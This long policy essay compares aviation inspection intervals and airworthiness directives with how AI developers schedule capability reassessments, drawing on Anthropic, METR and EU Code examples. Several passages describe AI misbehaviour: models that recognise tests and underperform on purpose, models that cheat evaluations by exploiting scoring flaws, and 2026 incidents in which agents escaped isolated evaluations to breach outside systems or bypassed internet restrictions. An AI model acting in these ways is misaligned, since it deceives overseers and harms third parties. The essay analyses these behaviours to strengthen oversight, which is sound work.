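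In May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". That would be enough to show that the model had passed an alert set at eight hours, but not whether it had passed one set at 30 hours. The sensible response to a saturated test is to treat it as missing data and go back to the full task, as the FAA may require airlines to do when their data is missing.

The third problem came from cheating, which is when a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. In June 2026, METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and didn't regard the results as robust.

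The scoring rule can determine whether a model triggers an alert. Suppose a model does 50 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the testers leave those tasks out and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the alert level is 60%, only the last two rules trigger an alert. The developer should choose the rule before it sees the results. If reasonable rules still disagree about whether a model has passed the alert level, it would be safer to do the full assessment, especially since finding a flaw in a test also takes some skill.

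### When a model recognises a test

Measuring an engine's temperature doesn't change how hot it runs, but a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues list the concealment of dangerous capabilities among the problems that set AI apart from older high-risk industries. Cheap automated tests may be especially vulnerable to this, because developers reuse the questions, many of which are public.

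Repeating the test wouldn't help if the model underperforms every time, and the problem could get worse as models improve. Suppose three successive models could get 40%, 50% and 60% on a test if they tried. The first doesn't recognise the test and scores 40%. The second recognises enough of it to underperform by a tenth, scoring 45%, and the third underperforms by three-tenths, scoring 42%. The developer would see progress stall even though the models' ability was still rising at the same rate.

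A developer can look for this by disguising tests as ordinary requests, comparing test results with what the model does in normal use, or fine-tuning the model to do its best. These checks take more effort than running a benchmark, and a model may recognise even a disguised test. A flat score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly for a model that seems to be improving at everything else.

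### Earlier or later

These problems make a low score harder to trust than a high one. Weak prompts, saturated tests and deliberate underperformance all make a model look less capable than it is. Cheating and leaked questions can make it look more capable, but the likely result is a few weeks of experts' time spent on an unnecessary full assessment, whereas missing a capability could do far more harm.

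A developer can therefore let almost any plausible indicator bring an assessment forward, much as an airline lets a rattle prompt a borescope inspection. The main danger is that most alerts will be false, in which case the experts will have less time to improve the tests and staff may start to ignore the alerts. By keeping a record of false alarms and missed capabilities, as the FAA asks some airlines to do, the developer could see whether the alert level needs to change.

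Postponing an assessment requires much stronger evidence, because the developer has to know how often the indicator misses something. Suppose full assessments have found ten significant capability gains, and the indicator flagged each one beforehand. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses no more than 5%, the developer would need 59 gains in a row without a miss. With two full assessments a year, that would take almost 30 years, even if every assessment found a gain. Developers could pool their results to reach 59 sooner, but an indicator that works for one company's models might not work for another's, and by then the early results would concern very different systems.

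Postponement seems reasonable in one situation. A small or specialised model may reach a compute limit while still scoring far below an older model that the developer has fully assessed and found safe. If it scores that far below on every relevant test, and the tests are unsaturated and run with serious elicitation, the developer could postpone the full assessment until the calendar limit. The developer shouldn't use the indicator to justify going past that date, because the calendar limit is there to catch what the indicator misses.

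## Inspecting after an event or a modification

Intervals and indicators help when a part or a model changes without anybody noticing, but other changes are obvious at once. If a pilot lands an airliner much too hard, mechanics have to check it for damage before the next flight, even if they inspected the landing gear the week before. With a 24-month interval and a hard landing in month three, waiting for the next scheduled inspection could leave a cracked fitting in place for another 21 months.

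The pilot usually reports a hard landing, and the flight data recorder can show how hard it was. Mechanics then do the special inspection described in the manufacturer's maintenance manual. They typically start by checking the landing gear and the surrounding structure for leaks, wrinkled skin and loose fasteners. If they find no damage, the aircraft can go back into service. Otherwise, they may have to remove parts and test them for cracks.

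After a lightning strike, mechanics look for burns and small holes where the current entered and left the aircraft, often at the nose, wing tips or tail. They also check electrical equipment such as the radios. This inspection covers only damage that the strike could have caused, so the regular inspections generally stay due on their old dates. Similarly, an AI developer that retests a model's hacking skills after a break-in shouldn't count that as a new full assessment, because it hasn't retested the model's biology skills.

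### Southwest flights 3472 and 1380

A hard landing concerns one aircraft, but a broken part may point to a weakness in every aircraft of the same design. A regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to everyone who operates the type, such as the order to switch off 787s periodically. The FAA issues these directives when it finds that the danger is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design", so even an airline that has never had the problem must inspect its aircraft.

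On 27 August 2016, a fan blade broke in an engine of Southwest Airlines flight 3472, a Boeing 737-700. Debris tore a 5-by-16-inch gash in the fuselage, according to Quality Magazine's *NDT on the Flight Line*, but nobody died. The engine was a CFM56-7B, which powers every 737 of that generation, so thousands of other engines had similar blades.

Within seven months, engineers had two better ways to look for cracks. According to the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019), workshops had to add an electrical test to overhauls from November 2016. In March 2017 the manufacturer, CFM International, introduced an ultrasonic test that mechanics can do with the engine on the wing.

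Making the ultrasonic test compulsory took longer. The FAA proposed a directive on 25 August 2017, almost a year after the failure. It would have given airlines six months to inspect some of the blades on engines with more than 15,000 flights, according to the magazine Aerospace America. *‘Uncontained’ CFM56-7 FBO Failures*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, explains that flights were counted from the engine's last visit to a workshop. CFM wanted a shorter deadline, but Southwest opposed that and noted that it didn't track how many flights each blade had made.

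The FAA still hadn't issued a final rule on 17 April 2018, when a blade broke in the same type of engine on Southwest flight 1380. Debris broke through the fuselage, the cabin lost pressure and a passenger died.

The proposed rule probably wouldn't have prevented the accident even if the FAA had finalised it immediately. The blades had made only 10,712 flights since their last overhaul, in September 2012, and at that rate would have taken over two more years to reach 15,000. The NTSB estimates that the crack had been growing for about 20,000 of the blades' 32,636 total flights, so it was already more than 9,000 flights old at the overhaul. Mechanics checked the blades then with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks, but the dye probably couldn't have revealed this one.

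By counting from the last workshop visit, the FAA in effect assumed that the visit had shown the blades to be sound. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted six months from a test whose elicitation was too weak to bring out a dangerous capability. When the FAA withdrew the proposal in September 2018, it said the proposed inspections had not adequately addressed the danger. According to the news service AIN's *U.S. Expands CFM Order to Newer Fan Blades* (2018), after the accident CFM counted flights since the blade was new, regardless of the last workshop visit.

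### Which blades, and by when

The FAA issued an emergency directive three days after the accident and widened it within two weeks. In October it shortened the repeat interval.

| Directive | Blades to inspect | First inspection | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2018 | All 24 in any engine with at least 30,000 flights | Within 20 days | None |
| 2 May 2018 | Every blade | By 20,000 flights or within 113 days, whichever is later | Every 3,000 flights |
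| 1 October 2018 | Every blade | By 20,000 flights, or before the next flight if already past that | Every 1,600 flights |

The first order covered 532 engines on US aircraft, and nearly 700 worldwide according to HMG Aerospace's *Additional CFM engine checks ordered*. The second, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2018), covered 3,716 US engines. The FAA therefore started with the engines that had flown the most, about a seventh of the US fleet.

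The phrase "whichever is later" reverses the usual rule. Without it, airlines would have had to ground every aircraft with a blade past 20,000 flights on the day the directive took effect. The 113 days gave them until early September. The same deadline applied if an airline didn't know how many flights a blade had made, so airlines couldn't use poor records to avoid an inspection.

The first repeat interval, 3,000 flights, lasted only a few months before it was cut to 1,600. CFM International (2018) estimated that 3,000 flights take one and a half to two years, so 1,600 take roughly a year or a little less. The FAA's October directive of the same title attributes the change to what CFM had learned from the inspections and from studying the cracks. Airlines that had already passed 1,600 flights got another 450, or about three months, to catch up. By late 2019, inspectors had found 15 more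 cracked blades across several airlines, bringing the total to 23. Southwest had been lubricating the broken blade's set more often than CFM recommended, so its maintenance alone can't easily explain the problem.

In July 2026 the FAA proposed another directive on these inspections because CFM had improved the ultrasonic method and enlarged the area that mechanics should examine. No new accident prompted the proposal. It would cover 4,553 engines on US aircraft, according to AeroCorner's *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG’s Fan Blades* (2026).

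These inspections were also cheap. The FAA estimated two hours of work per engine, costing $170, which made it easy to justify inspecting thousands of healthy engines to find a few cracked blades. A full assessment of an AI model can take weeks of experts' time, so an equivalent order would need a quicker first check.

### Changing the aircraft on purpose

Owners also modify aircraft, for example by adding an antenna for satellite internet or cutting a cargo door into an old airliner. In the United States, a company that designs a major change usually needs a supplemental type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the modified design. The company has to show that the aircraft still meets the safety rules and provide instructions for maintaining it.

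Those instructions may add inspections. For example, mechanics fitting an antenna drill through pressurised skin, and cracks tend to start at holes. The designer may therefore need to set a repeated inspection for a spot that had no specific inspection in the original maintenance programme. For most changes, the FAA asks for a new examination of only the modification and whatever it affects, not the whole aircraft. But the approval must come before the modified aircraft carries passengers.

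### The EU Code's grounds for looking again

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires something similar of AI developers. Under the first paragraph of Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. This duty is separate from the six-month update. The paragraph gives five examples, and the table pairs each with the closest aircraft event. The pairings are inferences and don't appear in the Code.

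| Ground for an update | Closest aircraft event |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer named in advance has come true | A landing harder than the manual allows |
| The model has changed, through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute | A modification |
| People use the model differently or build it into other systems | An airline moves an aircraft to much shorter routes |
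| The model or a similar one has had a serious incident or near miss | A blade breaks on another aircraft |
| Better test methods have appeared, or something has cast doubt on the old results | Engineers introduce an ultrasonic test for cracks |

The fifth ground also covers tests that turn out to be unrealistic. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said flight 1380 showed that a blade could fail differently than blades had in certification tests.

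The first ground is the least open to dispute, because every report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would stop holding. If a developer writes that its result covers only up to an hour of work on each problem, and later offers customers ten hours, the change is clearly material.

The other grounds depend more on judgement, and small changes can add up without triggering a reassessment. A developer might make ten updates that each improve the model's results on dangerous tasks by 5%. It could reasonably call each one immaterial, but together they improve the results by 63%. To avoid this, the developer should compare each new version with the last fully assessed version, not with its immediate predecessor.

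Any of these grounds requires the developer to do a full risk assessment as well as new paperwork, although it can keep the parts of the old assessment that are still valid. For example, if somebody finds a better way to elicit hacking skills, the developer doesn't automatically have to repeat its biology tests.

### Before release, or within a reasonable time

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment and the updated report before putting the new version on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers who want to follow the Code, notes that in most cases this includes tests by independent outsiders. A developer that gives a model powerful new tools therefore usually can't leave outside testing until after release.

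When an event is outside its control, the developer only has to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it. The Code sets much stricter deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to send the first report if its model helped to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines apply to notifying the authorities, not to testing the model again, whereas the FAA gave airlines 20 days to inspect the oldest blades. A developer could set its own deadline in advance, as Anthropic has with the 30 days it allows for some extra analyses.

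The rule about deliberate changes also applies only to versions that reach the market. A company might give a model new tools for its own staff or for a training run months before release. METR's draft covers more of this period by calling for quick tests before the developer gives a model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it to run significant internal operations. It also calls for them after each stage of post-training and each doubling of effective compute. METR presents the draft as an example and doesn't claim that following it would make the risks acceptable.

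METR also changed the trigger for updating a developer's report, from "changes" in a model's capabilities in the August 2025 version to "material changes" in November's. The November version gives a move to a higher risk tier as an example of what would undermine the old assessment. A move to a higher tier is easier to check than whether a change is "material", but tiers can be wide. The August version puts one boundary for hacking at tasks that take a median expert eight hours. A model that went from one-hour tasks to seven-hour tasks would stay below it, despite almost three doublings in task length. A developer that waited for a change of tier could use up most of its safety buffer before reassessing.

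An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, from April 2025, allowed for "partial or complete reassessment" after events such as new patterns of use. The partial option is worth keeping because a developer will be more willing to respond to minor events if it doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment each time.

After an incident, deciding which AI models count as similar is harder than deciding which engines do. The FAA can order an inspection of every CFM56-7B because the design has a name and airlines know which engines they own. METR's draft borrows the Code's criteria for judging whether one model is as safe as another, but a developer may know too little about a rival's unreleased model to apply them. The developer could follow the FAA's approach to blades with unknown histories and treat the rival's model as similar until it has evidence to the contrary.

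### The intrusions of 2026

A series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave developers a reason to look into one another's problems. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them isolated. In an independent investigation published that month, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

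On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work, and OpenAI did so again in September.

| Company | What it stopped | What happened next |
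|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training meant to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind | It restarted the large run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity evaluations with outside parties, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | It disclosed a fourth intrusion on 9 September |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards |

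OpenAI gave its August dates in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters reported the fourth intrusion in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

Accounts of what led to the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI had restarted its large run just over three weeks earlier. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1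 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

Some evidence suggests that one company's incident led others to look for the same fault. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's first disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. The news could have prompted Anthropic to search its old evaluations, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026), though that delay may have had nothing to do with the intrusions.

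These decisions were voluntary, and each organisation chose what to examine and how far back to go. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth intrusion, so either its first search missed one or another happened afterwards. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office can pass on what it learns from incident reports, and signatories must take this into account when they identify risks, but this is a much weaker requirement than an order to inspect within 20 days.

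An order modelled on the fan-blade directives might give developers 20 days to search the records of every evaluation in which one of their most capable agents could have reached the internet. They might then have another 113 days to search the rest, including any with no record of their set-up. Nobody has proposed this rule, but its first step would take fairly little work because developers would read existing logs rather than run new tests. The search could also find intrusions that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's intrusions went back to April, and if it had found and disclosed the first one promptly, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own evaluations before July.

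Such an order would have to cover evaluations and training runs as well as released models. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and the September incident during training, so a rule requiring assessment only before release would have caught neither in time.

Pausing the tests was sensible, but it also prevented the companies from running some of the assessments that an incident should prompt. Airlines rarely have this problem, because mechanics can inspect a grounded aircraft without endangering anyone outside the hangar. Anthropic's intrusions and the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, happened during tests. Before a developer needs an urgent reassessment, it should therefore have a test environment that outside experts have already tried and failed to break out of.

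## Extending or missing an interval

When inspectors kept finding cracked fan blades, the FAA shortened the interval between inspections. Airlines usually want longer intervals, and they may well be right when mechanics have done a task hundreds of times and found nothing.

### The evidence for a longer interval

According to the *Aviation Safety Inspector Guide* (2023), which Nigeria's civil aviation regulator (NCAA) wrote for its own staff, an airline that wants to extend an interval should provide service records showing that the part has no damage, wear or deterioration that needs attention. For an airframe, the inspector may also want an examination of at least one aircraft that has flown to within 5% of the current limit. If the limit is 750 flight hours, that aircraft must have flown at least 712.5 hours since its last inspection, so an airline that always inspects at 500 hours can't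 collect this evidence.

Mechanics can learn little about what happens at 1,000 hours, even from an aircraft that has flown 740. One solution is to extend the interval gradually. The NCAA allows airlines to lengthen engine intervals in steps agreed with the inspector. With steps of 10%, an airline would go from 750 hours to 825, then about 908, then about 998. Mechanics would see the engine's condition at each age before the airline asked to extend the interval again.

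One aircraft is also a very small sample. If one in ten has a fault, an aircraft picked at random will look fine nine times out of ten. The airline would have to examine 29 aircraft without finding the fault to be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in ten.

The regulator has to approve each change to an interval, except for parts that the airline manages under a reliability programme. The inspector can let a qualified airline employee examine the parts, but still reviews the data. If the data suggest that the longer interval would make the aircraft less reliable, the airline has to keep the old interval.

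### The A380's longer checks

Airbus had much more evidence than this when it lengthened the inspection intervals for its A380. *A380 MPD & base maintenance analysis* (Everest, 2018) reports that 13 airlines were flying 220 of the aircraft by April 2018. Airbus had raised the A check interval from 750 flight hours to 1,000 in 2016. In late 2017 it published a revision that let airlines extend the base check interval from 24 months to 36.

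The average A380 flew about 4,725 hours a year, so it went from an A check every 1.9 months to one every 2.5 months. Over 12 years, it would need four base checks instead of six. Airbus thought the two changes could reduce the cost of the main checks by 10%.

Airbus decided on each task separately, based on what mechanics had found when they did it. Many 24-month tasks moved to 36 months, and 48-month tasks to 72. Others kept their old intervals because Airbus wanted more reports from airlines first. This was inconvenient for airlines, which had to do any task still due at month 24 separately from the base check at month 36.

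The heavier structural inspections also stayed at six and 12 years. An aircraft in service for ten years could have had five 24-month checks but only one 72-month check, so Airbus had far fewer results from the heavier inspections. Evidence for extending a long interval builds up slowly, and an AI developer with an annual assessment would have the same problem.

Before adopting the new intervals, each airline had to take its own reliability record to its local regulator. Two were doing so for the 36-month check when Everest was writing. An aircraft would then have a "bridging check" at a convenient base check to move it onto the new schedule.

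### Running a little late

Sometimes an airline only needs a few extra days, perhaps because the hangar is full. On the A380, a task with an interval of more than 500 flights can be late by 5% or 250 flights, whichever is less. For a task due every 1,500 flights, that is 75 flights. A task with an interval of more than three years can be three months late.

An airline can exceed an interval repeatedly unless it has to deduct each delay from the next one. Suppose mechanics do a 72-month task at month 75. If the airline has to deduct the three months, the next one is due at month 144, as originally planned. If it doesn't, the next one is due at month 147, and the airline could be three months late again and do it at month 150. An airline that did this every time would have a 75-month interval that nobody had approved. US rules prevent this for the 100-hour inspection of light aircraft by requiring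 operators to deduct any extra hours from the next 100.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In its 2002 accident report, the NTSB traced the crash to the jackscrew, a threaded rod that tilts the horizontal part of the tail. The rod turns in a nut made of softer metal. The nut had too little grease, so its threads wore away until they failed, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

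Alaska's mechanics were supposed to grease the jackscrew regularly. At longer intervals, they also measured the play between the rod and the nut to see how worn the threads were. The airline had lengthened both intervals several times with the FAA's approval.

In the mid-1980s, Alaska Airlines greased the jackscrew every several hundred flight hours. By the mid-1990s, it did so every 1,600 hours. In July 1996, it replaced the hourly limit with a limit of eight months. At the rate its aircraft were flying, eight months was about 2,550 hours, almost 60% longer than the previous interval.

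The wear check had already lost its hour limit:

| From | Limit for the wear check | Approximate flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 5,000 flight hours | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 26 months | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 30 months | 9,550 |

In 1996 Alaska added four months to the interval, but the flying time between checks had risen by 3,150 hours since 1988. At the 1988 rate of flying, the extra four months would have added about 1,000 hours. The rest came from flying the aircraft more each month, which didn't count as an extension and so needed no approval.

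The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 7,200 flight hours or 30 months, whichever came first. Alaska's limit was also 30 months, but it didn't include flight hours. Mechanics last checked the accident aircraft in September 1997, so the next check was due in March 2000, about two months after the crash. Under the old 26-month limit, it would have been due in November 1999. If the aircraft flew as much as the fleet average, the recommended 7,200-hour interval would have ended in about August 1999.

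An earlier check might still have missed the problem, because the NTSB found the measuring procedure unreliable. In the 1997 check, mechanics first measured 0.040 inches of play, the maximum allowed, and planned to replace the nut. Others then repeated the measurement, got 0.033 inches and returned the aircraft to service. An AI developer could make the same mistake by getting a worrying test result and rerunning the test until the score fell below the alert level.

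The threads should have worn by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours, but the NTSB estimated that they had worn about 12 times as fast since that check. The play would take 7,000 hours to grow from 0.033 inches to 0.040 at the expected rate, but less than 600 at the estimated rate. The long interval between wear checks was therefore reasonable only if mechanics were greasing the jackscrew properly, and the wear check was the best way to find out whether they were. Alaska lengthened the intervals for both greasing and wear checks in the same year, which weakened both the maintenance and the check on it.

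The airline had little evidence for either change. The NTSB couldn't establish what information, if any, Alaska had given the FAA to support the greasing extensions before 1996. For the 1996 extension, Alaska relied on the manufacturer, which had lengthened its recommended greasing interval to 3,600 hours or 15 months. To extend the wear check, Alaska submitted the maintenance histories of five aircraft. Even if one aircraft in ten had a fault, five picked at random would all be free of it 59% of the time. Alaska was also asking to extend the whole C check, and nobody analysed the wear check separately. Airbus later did a separate analysis for each A380 task.

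The NTSB attributed the worn threads to insufficient lubrication. Its list of contributing factors included both extensions, the FAA's approval of them, and a design that had no backup if the threads failed. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to grease the jackscrew every 650 hours and check its wear every 2,000.

### Anthropic's three days

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its original policy. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, which led to better evaluations. Anthropic clarified the policy's ambiguous definition of the interval and doubled the interval to six months.

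The three-day delay was about 3% of the three-month interval, so an overrun allowance like the A380's 5% would have covered it. Anthropic could have added such an allowance and deducted any delay from the next interval. It needed a stronger reason than one late evaluation to double the interval.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, teams on the three-month schedule had to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. The other shortfalls Anthropic disclosed make this believable. Some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

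This is a reasonable argument. Suppose rushed tests every three months can detect only half of all dangerous gains, while thorough tests every six months can detect 90%. The rushed tests find their half sooner, on average six weeks after a gain appears instead of three months. But the thorough tests are still probably better, because the rushed ones never find the other half.

The argument doesn't show that six months is short enough, though. Anthropic explained how its staff were spending their time, but an airline seeking an extension also has to show that the part will last through it. The equivalent for Anthropic would be evidence that a model's danger changes little in six months.

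In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a requirement that had helped make the interval safe. Its tests were originally supposed to leave a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute, and reassessment was due after a fourfold increase. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold and still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. But Anthropic couldn't predict safety buffers with confidence, and its evaluations in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It replaced the figure with informal estimates. That was more honest than keeping a number it couldn't measure, but Anthropic lengthened the calendar limit while conceding that it didn't know how large the buffer was.

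Anthropic also had little record to draw on. The first policy had been in force for 13 months, long enough for about four evaluations at three-month intervals. Even if Anthropic had shown that none of them turned up anything important, the true chance of finding something important each time could have been as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. An airline can learn from every other operator of the same aircraft, but Anthropic had only its own models to learn from.

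### From evaluations to Risk Reports

In the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic replaced the old limits with Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones, and the six-month maximum is the only limit on how late a report can be. The latest version of the policy appears to be 3.4, from July 2026. Zinner noted in mid-November that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report.

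Anthropic said the rewrite would build on what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A Risk Report covers more than the old evaluations did, because Anthropic must weigh a model's capabilities against the safeguards and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also review any decision since the last report to start using a significantly riskier model internally.

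The policy partly makes up for the missing compute limit by requiring extra analyses between reports for significantly more capable or riskier models. Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis for an internal model.

The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier, not when its staff start using it. If staff started using it on 1 March and the company decided on 1 May that the risks were significantly greater, the analysis would be due on 31 May, three months after first use. Airlines can't delay a deadline this way, because flight hours count towards an inspection without anyone having to make a decision.

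Anthropic has kept to its six-month interval so far. It issued the first Risk Report under the new policy in February and the second on 14 August, ten days short of six months after the policy took effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second report covered the period to 15 July, so Anthropic used all 30 days it allows itself between the end of that period and publication. The 186-page report also revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

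Anthropic introduced the 30-day gap in July for much the same reason it gave in 2024. It wanted the reports to be thorough enough to remain useful for several months, and didn't want to add recent changes at short notice. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier and now "seems like quite a while". If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in a month.

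The extra time hasn't solved the problem of weak tests. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. This doesn't prove that the longer interval was a mistake, since METR's own tasks also became too easy for the best models. But the main reason for the extension was to develop better methods, so it is fair to ask whether it produced any.

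The Next Web reports that for eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. On a six-month schedule, at least one report would fall within any eleven-month period, but the people writing it would find such a fault only if somebody checked that the filters were on. That check could run every day, so there is no reason to tie it to a long report.

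### Is a flexible schedule safe enough?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change it at any time, so in his view it depends on trust. In a companion post, he argues that the company broke promises others had relied on, though he credits it for saying so openly. He mainly objects to Anthropic dropping its pledge not to go ahead without adequate safeguards, but the same objection applies to a schedule, because an outsider can't rely on a six-month limit if the company can replace it as month six approaches.

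Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes at Anthropic, says that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. The history of the intervals gives his view some support, since a rule that nobody can follow properly may produce paperwork instead of safety. The fourfold limit depended on a quantity that is hard to measure, and the company's methods turned out to be inadequate for the sixfold buffer.

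That is a good reason not to specify the tests years in advance, but a weaker reason not to set a deadline, because a date doesn't depend on any particular method. Anthropic seems to agree, since it kept the six months.

Anthropic can change the policy without outside approval, though the process has some checks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether six months is the right interval. An airline needs its regulator's approval to extend an interval, although the FAA's approval of Alaska Airlines' extension didn't prevent the crash of Flight 261.

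The greater danger of a limit set only in months is that progress could speed up without anybody noticing. Alaska's wear interval grew by about 2,150 flight hours simply because its aircraft flew more. Anthropic's intervals could lengthen in the same way, and the extra analyses would prevent this only if the company noticed the change in time. In October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner reports that a week later the company added that this had already happened.

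New releases have so far made up for some of this. Anthropic publishes a system card with test results for each new model, and the one for Claude Mythos 5.2 came less than three months after the August Risk Report. But on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders may therefore see fewer system cards while Anthropic's staff keep using newer models internally. The Risk Reports and the 30-day rule will matter more during the pause.

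Anthropic also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A typical bottleneck assessment also takes about 14 days. If Anthropic finishes the tests during the wait, and is prepared to hold the model back if the results are bad, it will depend less on having chosen the right interval.

### Comparing the evidence

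| Extension | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A380 base check, from 24 to 36 months | Findings on each task from airlines | Too few reports on some tasks, which kept their old intervals |
| Alaska's wear check, from 26 to 30 months | Maintenance histories of five aircraft | No separate analysis of the wear check |
| Anthropic's reassessment, from three to six months | Teams' experience of rushed testing | No data on how much danger could grow in six months |
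| Anthropic's move to Risk Reports without a compute limit | General lessons from two years of the old policy | No measured replacement for the compute limit |

Airbus had by far the best evidence, and it was also the most willing to leave an interval unchanged. Anthropic in 2024, like Alaska, had no data on the danger itself, but Anthropic wanted to use the extra time to improve its tests, whereas a longer interval did nothing to make Alaska's wear check more accurate. The lack of a disaster after Anthropic's extension isn't strong evidence in its favour, because Alaska's crash came more than three years after its last extension.

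### Questions for a proposed extension

Somebody who has to approve a longer interval for an AI developer could start with these questions, which are inferences from the cases above:

- Would a small overrun be enough? A team that needs an extra week doesn't need an extra three months. If the developer allows overruns, it should record each one and deduct it from the next interval.
- What did the assessments that would now disappear find in the past? Before going from three months to six, the developer can look at every second assessment. If one of them led to a new safeguard, the longer interval would have delayed that safeguard by three months.
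- Has any model gone almost the whole of the current interval without reassessment? If the developer has always reassessed after four months because of new releases, its record reveals little about six months and nothing about nine.
- Does the evidence cover each test that would become less frequent? Biology results may have been stable for a year while hacking skills doubled several times, in which case only the biology tests should move.
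- Is the developer relaxing anything else at the same time? If it also plans to check its filters less often, it should make the changes one at a time, so that each safeguard can still reveal a problem with the other.
- How much change would fit into the new interval if progress doubled in speed? If the answer is more than the safety buffer, the extension needs a compute limit or a capability indicator beside it.
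- Who can refuse, and have they seen the unredacted data? An approver who sees only the developer's summary is in much the same position as the FAA was with Alaska's C check.
- What finding would bring back the old interval? The developer should write this down before the extension starts, when it has no results to explain away.

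## Where an AI model differs from an aircraft

The questions for a proposed extension come from aviation, so they are useful only to the extent that an AI model resembles an aircraft. The two differ in at least six ways, each affecting a different decision about the schedule.

### Wear and growth

A regulator approves an airliner's condition before it enters service, and after that its condition mostly gets worse. An airliner becomes dangerous when it loses an ability, such as holding cabin pressure, whereas an AI model is dangerous because of the abilities it has. AI developers spend most of their effort on adding to those abilities.

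Once training stops, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) stay the same. An old assessment result can still become wrong, because outsiders develop better tools and prompts.

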